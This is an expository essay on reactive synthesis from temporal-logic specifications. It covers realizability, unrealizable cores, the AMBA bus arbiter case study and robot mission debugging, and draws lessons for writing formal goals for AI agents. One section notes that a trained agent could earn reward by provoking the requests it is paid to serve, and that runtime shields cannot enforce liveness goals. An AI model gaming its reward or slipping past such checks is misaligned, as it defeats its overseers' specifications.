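# Lessons from reactive synthesis for writing formal goals for AI agents

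## Reactive synthesis and formal goals: the basic ideas

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a program or circuit from a logical description of what it must do. The user writes the description, and a tool either returns a program or circuit that satisfies it however the environment behaves, or reports that none exists. This matters for AI because developers now give trained agents similar goals, written in a language exact enough for a computer to check. Such a goal may be impossible to meet, rest on a false belief about the world, or omit something its author took for granted. Users of synthesis tools have run into all of these faults in a setting where they can use mathematics to determine exactly what went wrong.

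### Systems that never finish

A reactive system runs without end, reading inputs from its environment and producing outputs in response, unlike a payroll program, which reads its input, computes and stops. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers as typical cases. Because a reactive system has no final answer to check, correctness has to concern the whole infinite sequence of inputs and outputs. A specification is a set of logical formulas that define which of those sequences are acceptable.

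A programmer who builds such a system by hand decides what it does at each step and then looks for mistakes. Verification automates the search for mistakes. The engineer supplies a program and a specification, and a tool looks for a run of the program that breaks the specification. Synthesis needs only the specification, from which a tool produces a program or circuit called the controller. Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann (2018), in *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis*, describe this as a move from the imperative to the declarative level, where the user states what should happen and the tool works out how. Synthesis saves labour, but the tool has only the formulas to work from. A programmer has the program's purpose in mind while writing it, and probably makes it do many sensible things that the specification never mentions.

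In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a program that is correct for a given specification or, in the wording of *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025), determining that none exists. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969 using infinite games, and Michael Rabin found a solution using automata on infinite trees. Both solutions started from a logic that takes so much computation to process that Larry Stockmeyer, in his 1974 thesis, thought any search for an efficient algorithm "foredoomed". Amir Pnueli's temporal logic requires much less computation, but in 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis from it still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, with one exponential for turning the formula into an automaton and another for making that automaton deterministic. A function that grows like 2^(2^n) passes four billion at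 n = 5. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recalled that the result discouraged research for a long time. Research revived in 2006, when Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published a fast algorithm for a restricted class of formulas known as GR(1). Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, applied it to realistic industrial hardware, including the arbiter of the AMBA on-chip bus. Synthesis tools have been compared in a yearly contest since 2014, and Fijalkow, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *The Futures of Reactive Synthesis*, record a good number of GR(1) applications in robotics and control by 2023.

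### A language for goals

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic, or LTL. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps. At each step, every variable is either on or off. LTL uses "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→) from ordinary logic and adds a few operators that refer to time.

| Operator | Holds at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2): two clients never hold a grant at the same time |
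| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F g1: client 1 gets a grant sooner or later |
| X p (next) | p holds at the next step | G((button ∧ here) → X ¬button): a lift button goes out one step after the lift stands at its floor |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | closed U stopped: the doors stay closed until the lift has stopped, and it does stop |
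| p W q (weak until) | as for U, except that q may never come if p holds for ever | closed W stopped: the doors stay closed until the lift has stopped, or for ever if it never stops |

The operators can nest. GF p means that p holds infinitely often, since at every step p holds either then or later. The formula G(r1 → F g1) requires that a grant g1 follows every request r1, at the same step or later. It sets no deadline, so a grant after a million steps also satisfies the formula.

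A safety property, such as G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2), forbids something bad, and any violation is visible after finitely many steps. A liveness property, such as F g1, requires something good to happen eventually. No finite stretch of behaviour can refute it, because the good thing may still happen.

### Synthesis as a game

A specification relates inputs to outputs, but a controller must be a function that produces each output from the inputs so far, before later inputs are known. Pnueli called the step from relations to functions the essence of synthesis, and early researchers underrated it. Around 1981, Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson, each using his own temporal logic, treated a specification as implementable whenever it was satisfiable, meaning that at least one acceptable sequence of inputs and outputs exists. Pnueli remarked that the resulting programs are acceptable only if the environment cooperates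 fully.

Researchers now treat synthesis as a game between two players, the system and the environment. In each round the environment sets the inputs, then the system reads them and sets the outputs. The game goes on forever, and the system wins if the resulting sequence meets the specification. A strategy is a rule that determines a player's next move from the history of play. The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins against every possible sequence of inputs, and unrealizable otherwise. The winning strategy is the controller, and it never needs more than finite memory. The environment is modeled as an opponent so that the controller has to handle every input sequence, which doesn't require assuming that the environment is hostile.

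A specification can be unrealizable in two ways. It may be inconsistent, like g ∧ ¬g, so that no sequence satisfies it. Or it may be satisfiable but require outputs that depend on future inputs. For example, G(g ↔ X r) requires the output g exactly when the input r will arrive at the next step. Many sequences satisfy this formula, but no controller can guarantee it, because the controller must choose its output before the next input arrives.

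Solving the game means working backwards. For the simplest goal, G p, the solver starts with the set of all states where p holds. It removes each state from which some input leaves the system with no reply that stays in the set, then repeats the test on the smaller set until no more states can be removed. The remaining states form the winning region, and the controller only has to stay inside it. Liveness goals need several such computations nested in one another. In games of this kind one player always has a winning strategy, so when the system has none, the environment does. The environment's winning strategy is called a counterstrategy, and it proves that no controller exists.

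### The two-client arbiter

An arbiter shares one resource, for instance a communication bus, among several clients. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, use a version with two. The inputs are the requests r1 and r2 and an access signal a, which is on when the resource is available. The outputs are the grants g1 and g2. The specification has three guarantees:

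- φ1: G(r1 → F g1), every request from client 1 is eventually granted;
- φ2: G(r2 → F g2), likewise for client 2;
- φ3: G(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)), no grant while access is off.

The three are consistent because they all hold when access is always on, client 1 requests and receives a grant at every step, and client 2 never makes a request.

Suppose the environment switches r1 on at the first step and off from then on, and keeps a off throughout. An arbiter that ever issues a grant breaks φ3 at that step, and one that never does breaks φ1 because the opening request goes unanswered. The specification is therefore unrealizable. The counterstrategy is a two-state machine that emits r1 in its initial state, then moves to the other state and emits nothing more. Its outputs don't depend on the grants, so one fixed input sequence defeats every arbiter. For many other unrealizable specifications, no single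 sequence defeats every controller, and the counterstrategy must adapt its inputs to what the controller does.

A counterstrategy shows how the environment can defeat the system. To find which requirements conflict, an engineer can compute an unrealizable core. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) defines this as an unrealizable set of guarantees that becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. The arbiter has two cores, {φ1, φ3} and {φ2, φ3}. The pair {φ1, φ2} is realizable, since an arbiter can grant both clients at every step. Deleting φ1 would leave the conflict between φ2 and φ3, so a repair has to resolve both cores. Only φ3 belongs to both, so it is the only guarantee whose removal alone would make the specification realizable. Adding guarantees can never help, because each one constrains the system further without restricting the environment.

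With a few more formulas, such conflicts become hard to spot by eye. Maoz and Shalom analyse a three-floor lift that must start on the lowest floor, move at most one floor per step, go up only when a request is pending, answer every request and visit every floor infinitely often. Each requirement looks reasonable, but if nobody ever presses a button, the lift can never leave the lowest floor, so it never visits the upper floors. This specification has six cores, and the ban on going up without a request is the only guarantee common to all six. Bloem and colleagues specify a realizable version that keeps the ban but replaces the visits to every floor with a requirement that the idle lift come down and park at the bottom.

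The arbiter also has a natural repair, which is to add the assumption GF a, that access is on infinitely often. The guarantees then have to hold only if the assumption does, and a simple controller wins by granting both clients whenever a is on. If the designer also forbids simultaneous grants, the controller can alternate between the clients whenever a is on, using one bit of memory to record whose turn it is.

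The repair works only if the arbiter reads a before it answers. Kress-Gazit and Torfah define their game with the system moving first in each round, and in that order GF a is not enough. The environment can make one request, watch the arbiter's outputs, and keep access on as long as the arbiter has not granted it. If the arbiter never grants the request, the request fails even though access was always available. If the arbiter does grant it, the environment switches access off for that single step, which breaks φ3, and then leaves it on forever, so the assumption still holds. Whether the goal is achievable therefore depends on who moves first, which the formulas do not specify.

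The other way to remove the conflict is to weaken the guarantees. Kress-Gazit and Torfah replace φ1 with G(r1 → ((¬a ∨ g2) W g1)), and φ2 with its mirror image. Client 1 can now be kept waiting only while access is off or client 2 holds a grant, so an arbiter without access can grant nothing and still meet the guarantees. But the new guarantees also allow an arbiter that grants client 2 whenever access is on and never grants client 1, which the original φ1 ruled out. At every step either access is off or g2 is on, so the weak until holds even if g1 never does.

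### Assumptions and guarantees in GR(1)

With GF a added, the arbiter's specification has become a promise with a condition attached, and GR(1) makes this the standard shape. At its core stands the formula

(GF p1 ∧ … ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn)

in which each p is a condition that the environment should bring about infinitely often and each q a condition that the system must bring about infinitely often. A full GR(1) specification also lists, for each side, which initial states and which single steps are allowed.

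The arbiter fits the GR(1) form after a small change. G(r1 → F g1) is not of the form GF q, but the designer can add a variable w1 that turns on when client 1 asks without being served and turns off at the next g1. Every request from client 1 is eventually granted exactly when w1 is off infinitely often. With w2 for client 2, the formula becomes GF a → (GF ¬w1 ∧ GF ¬w2), and the designer adds φ3 to the list of allowed steps. Bloem and colleagues solve such games in a number of symbolic operations of order m·n·N², where N is the number of states. The arbiter has seven Boolean variables, so N is 128 and the bound is on the order of 2·128², or about 33,000. N doubles with each further variable, so GR(1) is fast only by comparison with full LTL.

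The arrow is ordinary logical implication. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues set out the four possible cases in a small matrix. The specification is violated only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees do not. If an assumption fails, the specification is satisfied whether or not the guarantees hold.

In the arbiter, suppose that access goes off and never returns. The controller remains correct even though requests pile up unanswered. It still cannot start issuing grants without access, because no finite number of steps can establish that a will stay off, and if a did return, the breach of φ3 would count. An assumption about single steps, by contrast, can be broken permanently and detectably. If the designer had assumed that the two clients never make a request at the same step, one simultaneous request would break the assumption in this way. In the controllers that Bloem and colleagues construct,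 the response to such an illegal input is arbitrary. Standard synthesis does not make a controller degrade gracefully unless the designer asks for it.

The controller can also satisfy the implication by making an assumption false. The GR(1) algorithm counts a strategy as winning if it either reaches each guarantee in turn, over and over, or eventually stays forever among states where some assumption is false. A specification is well-separated if the controller cannot force the environment to break the assumptions. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2018) call solutions that exploit a lack of separation valid but usually undesired. The arbiter cannot force a violation this way, since nothing it does affects a.

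### Correct relative to what?

Advocates of synthesis accurately call its products correct by construction, meaning correct relative to the specification. Kress-Gazit and Torfah stress that a controller is only as good as the formulas that produced it. An unrealizable specification is easy to notice because the tool returns no controller. But if a specification leaves something out, the tool still returns a controller, and nothing indicates which choices the formulas required and which were left to the tool.

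Without the access signal, the arbiter's specification requires that every request is eventually granted and that two grants never occur at once. Finkbeiner points out that a machine can meet this specification by ignoring its inputs and alternating grants between the two clients forever. Most designers would call that a fault, since clients receive permission they never asked for. A specification is incomplete if some unwanted controller satisfies it. No tool can test for that, because "unwanted" depends on what the designer had in mind. A specification is vacuous if it is satisfied in a way that leaves part of it with no effect, and tools can often detect this, for example when the event that should trigger a response never occurs.

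It is hard to tighten an incomplete specification correctly. To rule out the alternating arbiter, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest turning the implication into an equivalence, G(r1 ↔ F g1). Suppose client 1 makes no request at the first step and one at the second. The formula then forbids all future grants to client 1 because of the first step, but requires one because of the second, so it is unrealizable. The designer wants a rule against granting client 1 when none of its requests is pending, and that takes either an extra variable like w1 or an operator that refers to the past. Specialists made this mistake in an article about specification errors, on an example with only two clients, which suggests that such mistakes are easy to make.

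Reading the finished controller is a poor way to catch errors in the formulas, so they have to be caught in the formulas themselves. Kress-Gazit and Torfah print an arbiter produced by Acacia+, a synthesis tool, next to one written by hand. The handwritten arbiter is a short loop that grows by one "if" for each client. The synthesized one needs four states for two clients and fifteen for three, and its branches are so tangled that few people would check them line by line.

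### Where formal goals enter a learned agent

A learned agent, such as a reinforcement-learning policy or a language model that uses tools, gets its behaviour from training. No solver derives that behaviour from a specification, so a formal goal, meaning a goal written in a language with exact semantics, has to influence the agent in another way. There are three ways to do this, and the arbiter can illustrate them all.

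A formal goal can supply the training reward. A program monitors the agent's behaviour and gives a reward when the agent makes progress on the formula. For example, an agent learning to run the arbiter might earn a point each time w1 or w2 turns off. Training then favours whatever behaviour earns points. Whether that behaviour satisfies φ1 and φ2 depends on how the designer translated a condition on infinite runs into finite rewards. In this example, an arbiter that left its clients waiting would earn nothing, but an agent with any influence over the requests could earn more by provoking them.

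The goal can also be used to check the agent's output. A language model writes the arbiter's code, and a test suite or a verification tool accepts or rejects it. A test can catch a safety violation, such as a grant issued without access, but no test of finite length can show that a request will never be granted. To check this liveness requirement, the tester has to either set a deadline, which is stricter than φ1, or use a tool that reasons about all runs of the program.

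Finally, the goal can take the form of rules enforced at run time by a shield. A shield is derived from a specification and blocks or replaces the agent's actions. A shield for φ3 is trivial to build because it only has to force both grants off whenever a is off, whatever the agent proposed. Blocking cannot enforce φ1, because an agent can violate it by never serving client 1, even though no single action breaks the rule. A shield could enforce φ1 only by issuing grants itself, which is the arbiter's job.

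## The AMBA bus arbiter: specifying an industrial standard

The two-client arbiter has an industrial counterpart in the AMBA bus arbiter, which engineers have had to specify from a document they didn't write. AMBA (Advanced Microcontroller Bus Architecture) is a standard from the chip designer ARM for communication between the parts of a chip. Its main bus, the Advanced High-performance Bus (AHB), connects devices such as processor cores and memory, and an arbiter decides which of them may use it. Bloem and colleagues published a formal specification of this arbiter in 2007 and a summary of the case study in 2011. Other groups then rewrote, corrected and timed the specification, and it became a routine test for synthesis tools. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) lists 108 benchmark problems based on it.

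### What the arbiter controls

Up to sixteen masters and sixteen slaves share the bus. A master starts a read or a write, and a slave can only respond. The bus is pipelined, so one master can send data while another sends an address and others request access. A device's reaction to a signal becomes visible to the other devices one clock tick later. An access can be a single transfer or a burst of several, and a master can request a locked access, which no other master may interrupt. Master 0 gets the bus when no master requests it.

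| Signal | Set by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| HBUSREQ[i] | master i | master i requests the bus |
| HLOCK[i] | master i | master i wants its access locked |
| HBURST | current owner | length of the access: one transfer, four, or unspecified (INCR) |
| HREADY | slave | the slave has finished with the current data |
| HGRANT[i] | arbiter | master i will own the bus at the next tick if HREADY is on |
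| HMASTER | arbiter | the number of the master that owns the bus |
| HMASTLOCK | arbiter | the current access is locked |

Bloem and colleagues simplified the standard a little by leaving out bursts of eight and sixteen transfers, which would only have made the specification longer, and an optional feature that lets a slave suspend ("split") a transfer and resume it later. They specified the rest with four assumptions, A1 to A4, and eleven guarantees, G1 to G11.

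### Two assumptions and a fairness guarantee

Assumption A2 is the shortest formula in the specification:

GF HREADY

Slaves must be ready infinitely often, with no limit on how long they take each time. The arbiter depends on this because G1 forbids it from starting a new access right after a step with HREADY off, and G6 keeps the bus with its owner until a new access starts. If a slave never became ready, no new access could start and the bus would stay with its current owner forever.

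Assumption A1 concerns locked bursts of unspecified length:

G((HMASTLOCK ∧ HBURST = INCR) → X F ¬HBUSREQ[HMASTER])

During such a burst, the owner must lower its request at some later step. Without this rule, an owner could hold the bus forever by keeping its request up, because G2 makes the arbiter wait for the request to drop before starting another access. This rule's formula does not have the GR(1) shape, so Bloem and colleagues added a variable, BUSREQ, that copies the current owner's request signal, and encoded the rest as a three-state automaton. They could have written a copy of the formula for each master instead, but the single variable let their tool handle considerably larger arbiters.

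G9 is the fairness guarantee, and it applies to every master i:

GF(¬HBUSREQ[i] ∨ HMASTER = i)

G9 requires that any master that requests the bus without interruption eventually own it. ARM's standard has no such requirement, and a designer may choose fixed priorities, under which a busy master with the highest priority can keep all the others off the bus. Bloem and colleagues added G9, remarking that without it the arbiter need not serve any master at all.

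An arbiter can easily exploit this. It gives the bus to Master 0 at the first tick, as G11 requires, and never makes another decision. The other guarantees restrict how the bus may pass between masters and what happens during a locked access. This arbiter satisfies all of them because the bus stays with Master 0 and no access is ever locked. It doesn't need A1 or A2, because it satisfies the guarantees even if the bus freezes. Both assumptions are in the specification because of G9. Omitting G9 therefore makes the specification incomplete and also easier to realize.

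*Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) describes a tool that proposes assumptions to repair unrealizable specifications, and tests it by deleting A2, GF HREADY, from the specifications of arbiters for two, four and eight masters. For two masters, one proposal was G(HREADY ∨ X HREADY), meaning that the slave is ready at least every second step. This is much stricter than A2, since a slave that spends three steps on its data already violates it. All the other proposals required HMASTER to change infinitely often. But the arbiter sets HMASTER and could make such an assumption false by leaving the bus with the same master, so the repaired specification is not well-separated. The tool found formulas related to the deleted assumption, but someone who knows the hardware still has to decide which of them is true of real slaves.

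### From ARM's document to formulas

The standard leaves many aspects of the arbiter undefined. Bloem and colleagues recall long discussions about how someone building a bus device might read the text, and which behaviour the arbiter should therefore allow. They add that an engineer writing the arbiter by hand would face the same problem.

A1 shows how far readings of the standard can differ. Bloem and colleagues justify it by saying that the standard forbids a master from keeping its request up during a locked burst of unspecified length. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016), which returns to the AMBA case with a new specification language, reports that the standard does not state this explicitly. In its version of A1, the master must eventually give up its request for the lock but may go on requesting the bus. Synthesis cannot settle the disagreement, because both versions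 are realizable. The paper also points out that nothing in the manual guarantees that the arbiter will grant a lock, whereas the formal specification requires it to lock the bus whenever the next master requests a lock.

Roychoudhury, Mitra and Karri found gaps in the standard with a different method. In *Using formal techniques to Debug the AMBA System-on-Chip Bus Protocol*, they modelled the bus by hand and used a model checker, an automatic verification tool, to test whether every master requesting the bus eventually gets it. They assumed that the arbiter is fair and that slaves always recover from a split. With two masters and one slave, the model checker found a violation in 0.17 seconds.

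The violation occurs because the bus is pipelined. Master 1 finishes a burst in cycle 2, and master 2 takes over in cycle 3. In cycle 3 the slave also announces a split for master 1's last transfer. The arbiter checks who owns the bus in that cycle, finds master 2, and records master 2 as suspended. It then ignores master 2's requests until the slave reports that it can serve master 2 again. The slave has no record of suspending master 2, so it never sends that report. Roychoudhury and colleagues traced the fault to the standard's failure to make clear that the arbiter has to check who owned the bus in the previous cycle. In *Ambiguity in the AMBA AHB Specification*, researchers at UC Irvine describe a similar case, in which a slave that combines two responses in one clock cycle can lead to deadlock. They complain that designers have to discover such cases for themselves and that two devices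 may each conform to the standard and still fail to work together, but they do not call the protocol incorrect.

Both of the faults that others found in the standard involve split transfers, which Bloem and colleagues had left out of their formal arbiter for simplicity. Checking the arbiter's formulas therefore could not have exposed either fault.

The signals in ARM's document were not enough to specify even the parts of the standard that Bloem and colleagues covered, so they added three, all set by the arbiter. START marks the beginning of an access, DECIDE marks the step at which the arbiter chooses the next owner, and LOCKED stores whether that owner asked for a lock. Without DECIDE, it is hard to require the arbiter to base its choice on the requests present when it chooses, because nothing in the standard marks that moment. Bloem and colleagues' handwritten arbiter contained much the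 same signals, so the need for them came from the problem rather than from synthesis. The signals also add detail that an implementer of the standard could choose differently.

ARM's helpdesk read a preliminary version of the paper and very quickly found some errors in the specification. Bloem and colleagues take this as anecdotal evidence that people with no background in formal methods can understand such formulas, and it probably is. It also shows that they had not found those errors with their own tool. Readers can miss errors too. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov, 2014) prints the whole specification on one page, and its G2 lacks the negation in front of HBUSREQ. As printed, G2 allows the arbiter to start a new access while the owner of a locked burst is still requesting the bus. It also blocks all new accesses if the owner drops its request immediately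 and never raises it again. The other masters would then wait forever, which violates G9, so no arbiter can satisfy the specification as printed. The error is presumably only in the printed version.

Bloem and colleagues report that the effects of their own mistakes were immediately apparent, because either the specification became unrealizable or the arbiter behaved nonsensically. Finding the cause was "not at all easy", and the difficulty prompted work on debugging tools. They also doubt that they would have reached a consistent and complete specification without synthesis. The claim about consistency is sound, because contradictory requirements cannot pass a realizability check. Passing the check does not show that a specification is complete, however, and a second group soon took up the question of completeness.

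### The missing assumptions

*Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2010) rewrote the arbiter's specification with nine assumptions and twelve guarantees. The journal version (Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2013) reports that "some important assumptions were missing" from its predecessor.

Five assumptions are new, and all five involve HTRANS, a signal that the first specification did not contain. The bus owner uses it to mark each step as the first transfer of a sequence, a continuation, or idle. Under the new assumptions, an idle bus cannot go straight to a continuation, no transfer takes place when nobody requests the bus, and the control signals keep their values while the slave is not ready. The first specification could express only that HBURST keeps its value while the slave is not ready, because it had no variable for the rest. Godhal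 and colleagues also changed when a master lowers its lock signal, following an answer on ARM's support site. After these changes, START and LOCKED were redundant, and the specification needed only one new auxiliary signal, GRANTED.

The first arbiter was correct even without these assumptions. An assumption only narrows the range of environments that a controller has to handle, so an arbiter that meets its guarantees without the assumption also meets them when the assumption is true. Leaving the assumption out makes synthesis less efficient, because the tool has to account for behaviour that no real master shows. A realizability check reveals a missing assumption only if no controller can meet the guarantees without it. Bloem and colleagues also tested their arbiter by connecting it to handwritten masters and clients, and it worked without problems, but such a test will not expose an assumption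 that the arbiter can do without. The published specification therefore passed its checks while lacking assumptions that they apparently had not noticed. Their 2011 account cites the rewritten version only as one that "can be synthesized more efficiently than ours".

The gain in efficiency was large. Godhal and colleagues reran the old specification on their own machine and, for each number of masters, compared their results with the better of the published figure and the rerun.

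| Masters | Time, old specification | Time, rewritten | Gates, old specification | Gates, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 s | 1 s | 982 | 182 |
| 6 | 677 s | 86 s | 12,448 | 1,443 |
| 8 | 7,931 s | 146 s | 36,000 | 2,431 |
| 9 | 2,000 s | 550 s | 50,012 | 3,047 |
| 10 | 18,789 s | 630 s | 45,912 | 2,825 |
| 16 | no result | 3,630 s | no result | 6,056 |

With the rewritten specification, synthesis for ten masters took under eleven minutes instead of about five hours, and the circuit had fewer than 3,000 gates instead of about 46,000. Synthesis also succeeded for sixteen masters, the most the standard allows. The older figures are for the 2007 specification. By 2011, Bloem and colleagues needed about an hour and a half for ten masters and could handle twelve in 21 hours. Compared with their 2011 time, the speed-up for ten masters is closer to ninefold than thirtyfold, though the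 times come from different machines. We cannot tell how much of the speed-up came from the new assumptions, because the signals and several guarantees also changed.

The rewriting left at least one gap between the prose and the formulas. Godhal and colleagues describe their fairness guarantee as serving every master that has made a request. Their formula, G(HBUSREQ[i] → F(¬HBUSREQ[i] ∨ HMASTER = i)), is logically equivalent to the old G9 and weaker than this description. It holds even if a master repeatedly requests the bus and withdraws the request without ever getting the bus.

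### Advice for writers of specifications

Godhal and colleagues then specified the other two components of the bus, the master and the slave, and drew four pieces of advice from the work. The first is to begin with a simplified design, get a realizable specification that synthesizes quickly, and only then add the complications. They wrote the master's specification with data and address signals one bit wide, and widened them to 32 bits once it worked. The second is to write the properties in the order in which events occur, so the arbiter's rules for requesting come first, then those for granting, then those for transfers. The third is to use auxiliary signals wherever inputs and outputs alone cannot describe the situation. The fourth is to take special care with requirements that something happen eventually, because these were the hardest to synthesize and took the most time.

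The advice is mainly about getting a tool to finish. Starting small also makes the cause of a fault easier to find, a task Bloem and colleagues found very difficult, because a fault that appears after one addition is probably related to that addition. None of the four rules would have revealed that the formulas ignored the HTRANS signal. Someone had to go back to ARM's document to notice the omission.

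### Synthesized and handwritten circuits

With one master, the arbiter that Bloem and colleagues synthesized was about as large as the one they wrote by hand. The handwritten circuit hardly grew as they added masters, but the synthesized one grew fast, and at ten masters it was about a hundred times larger. It was also too complicated for anyone to modify easily, even though it served the masters in rotation, which is the simplest way to be fair.

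Godhal and colleagues don't give the size of a handwritten arbiter for comparison. They shrank the arbiter for ten masters about sixteenfold, so if the hundredfold gap held for the circuit they started from, theirs would still be about six times the size of a handwritten one. Its size also still grows with the number of masters, from 182 gates for two to 6,056 for sixteen. Their results are better for the master and the slave, which don't have to coordinate a growing number of competitors. The tool produced the master in 8.3 seconds with 157 gates and the slave in 21.5 seconds with 214, and they judge both circuits very small even compared with manual implementations.

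### Cost of the tool and cost of the specification

Bloem and colleagues could not explain why their tool took longer for nine masters than for ten, or why the circuit for nine was smaller than the one for eight. These irregularities suggest that running time and circuit size depended on something besides the difficulty of the task.

Synthesis tools usually store sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that evaluate a Boolean formula by testing its variables in a fixed order. A set that needs a small graph under one order can need an enormous one under another, so tools search for better orders as they run. *Revisiting the AMBA AHB bus case study* (Filippidis and Murray, 2015) compared eight combinations of specification and tool settings. Filippidis and Murray concluded that strategies had grown unmanageably large in earlier studies because the tools did not reorder variables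 while constructing the strategies. With reordering switched on, they synthesized arbiters for up to eighteen masters from both the original specification and their own revision.

The original wording was therefore not the only cause of the limit of ten or twelve masters. But the diagnosis may not fit every earlier tool. Filippidis and Murray took their measurements in the synthesizer Slugs, while Bloem and colleagues report that their own tool spent most of its time constructing the strategy, and most of that time reordering, so a lack of reordering can hardly have been its problem.

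The specification still made a large difference to speed. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* reports that synthesis with reordering is slow for the original specification and fast for the revised one, if the fairness guarantees stay separate. Without reordering, synthesis runs out of memory for both. Much of the gain came from the encoding. The revision represents the lock requests of all masters with two bits instead of one bit per master, and stores the numbers of the current and next owner as integers. Together these changes cut synthesis time by a factor of about a hundred. Godhal and colleagues had added assumptions to the specification, but the revision drops one of the original four. This is A3, which says that a master requesting a lock always requests the bus as well, and the arbiter remains realizable without it.

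The revision can also merge the fairness guarantees for all the masters into one automaton, which waits for each master in turn to be served or to stop requesting the bus. The merged version is equivalent to the separate formulas but avoids the memory problem even without reordering. With it, synthesis for sixteen masters took about five minutes, and the largest arbiter served 33 masters, twice as many as the bus allows.

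Synthesis time and the size of the arbiter still depend on the number of masters. Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov call this unexpected, because an arbiter for one more master is nearly the same. They changed the synthesis task rather than the wording, and had their tool synthesize a component that serves a single master and works in a ring of any number of copies. Each copy acts when a token reaches it. They had to adapt the specification so that each copy could work from local information. The tool produced a component with 14 states in about an hour.

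## Robot missions: explaining and repairing unrealizable specifications

Bloem and colleagues knew temporal logic well and noticed at once when a mistake had made their arbiter unrealizable, but they struggled to find the cause. Many people who want to instruct a robot don't know temporal logic at all. LTLMoP (Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning), an open-source toolkit from Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues at Cornell, lets them write a mission in structured English, a fixed set of sentence patterns that a parser translates into LTL. The toolkit then synthesizes a controller with the GR(1) algorithm and runs it on a simulated or physical robot. When no controller exists, users need an explanation in terms of the English sentences they wrote.

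### A mission with one assumption missing

In *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit work through a fire-fighting mission. A robot enters a house from the porch and patrols the rooms. If it meets a person, it stays there and radios for help. If it finds a hazardous item, it carries it to the porch. The environment controls what the robot senses, and the robot controls its actions and location. The toolkit they use adds formulas that let the robot move only between adjacent rooms. The mission is realizable, and the synthesized controller has 216 states.

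| Sentence | Formula | Part |
|---|---|---|
| If you were in porch then do not person | G(porch → X ¬person) | assumption |
| If you did not activate carrying item then always not porch | G(¬carrying → X ¬porch) | guarantee |
| Do radio if and only if you are sensing person | G(X radio ↔ X person) | guarantee |
| If you are activating radio or you were activating radio then stay there | G((radio ∨ X radio) → same location at the next step) | guarantee |

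Raman and Kress-Gazit delete the assumption. The environment can now make a person appear while the robot is on the porch carrying nothing. The robot must then radio, which requires it to stay where it is, but it must also leave the porch because it is carrying nothing, so it has no legal move. Each of the three rules is sensible, and they conflict only on the porch.

The deleted sentence is an odd assumption about a house in an emergency, since neighbours and escaping residents could easily be standing on the porch. The mission includes it to keep the three rules from conflicting. An exception that lets the robot stay on the porch while it is radioing, or just after it stops, would resolve the same conflict without assuming anything about where people are.

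### Contradictory goals, blocked goals and empty controllers

A user whose mission fails needs to know whether the goal contradicts itself or the environment can block it. "Always not porch" together with "Visit porch" is unsatisfiable, and no assumption about people or fires can make the robot achieve both. A rule that sends the robot to the porch one step after it senses a person is satisfiable but unrealizable. The robot satisfies the rule if nobody ever appears, but it cannot get from the bedroom to the porch in one step, so the environment can make the robot fail by making a person appear in the bedroom.

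Raman and Kress-Gazit also distinguish two ways the robot can lose. In a deadlock, as on the porch, the environment drives the robot into a state with no legal move. In a livelock, the robot can move forever, but the environment prevents it from reaching one of its goals.

Synthesis succeeds when the assumptions contradict each other. Raman and Kress-Gazit take the impossible porch mission and add the assumption that the robot both senses a person and does not. No environment can meet this assumption, so the implication from assumptions to guarantees is always true and every controller satisfies it. The GR(1) algorithm returns an automaton with initial states but no transitions. LTLMoP lets a controller remain in its current state, so the robot stays at its starting point forever.

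Nobody would write that assumption deliberately, but separate assumptions can contradict each other in ways that are harder to notice. LTLMoP therefore checks whether the automaton has any transitions and warns the user if it has none. Raman and Kress-Gazit report in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* that their analysis covers every way the robot's side of a specification can fail, but misses some faults in the assumptions.

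### How the tools locate a fault

LTLMoP starts with the tests that need the least computation. It checks whether the initial conditions contradict each other, whether the single-step rules do, and whether each goal is compatible with those rules, both at the step that reaches the goal and at the step after it. These tests miss contradictions that take several steps to appear.

To check whether the environment can force a deadlock from an initial state, the tool works backwards from the states where the robot has no legal move, much as a solver does for a goal of the form G p. If the environment cannot force a deadlock, it must be blocking a goal, so the tool removes all the goals and puts them back one at a time until synthesis fails. It then highlights the sentences involved.

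In a large specification, the highlighted part can still be too long to understand. *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies* (Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, 2009), on which the robot work builds, therefore begins by computing an unrealizable core. An older method removes one guarantee at a time and leaves it out if the remaining guarantees are still unrealizable, which takes one realizability check per guarantee. The paper instead uses delta debugging, a method from software testing, to try to discard many guarantees at once. Delta debugging splits the set in half and tests each half. If one half is unrealizable, the search continues there. Otherwise, the method cuts the set into smaller pieces and tests each piece, as well as the set without that piece.

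They never remove assumptions, because the environment could then defeat the user with behaviour that the user had ruled out. Removing guarantees gives the system more legal moves, which can make a core harder to explore than the full specification, so they also remove output signals. When an output is removed, each guarantee counts as satisfied if some values of that output would satisfy it, and the user no longer has to choose those values.

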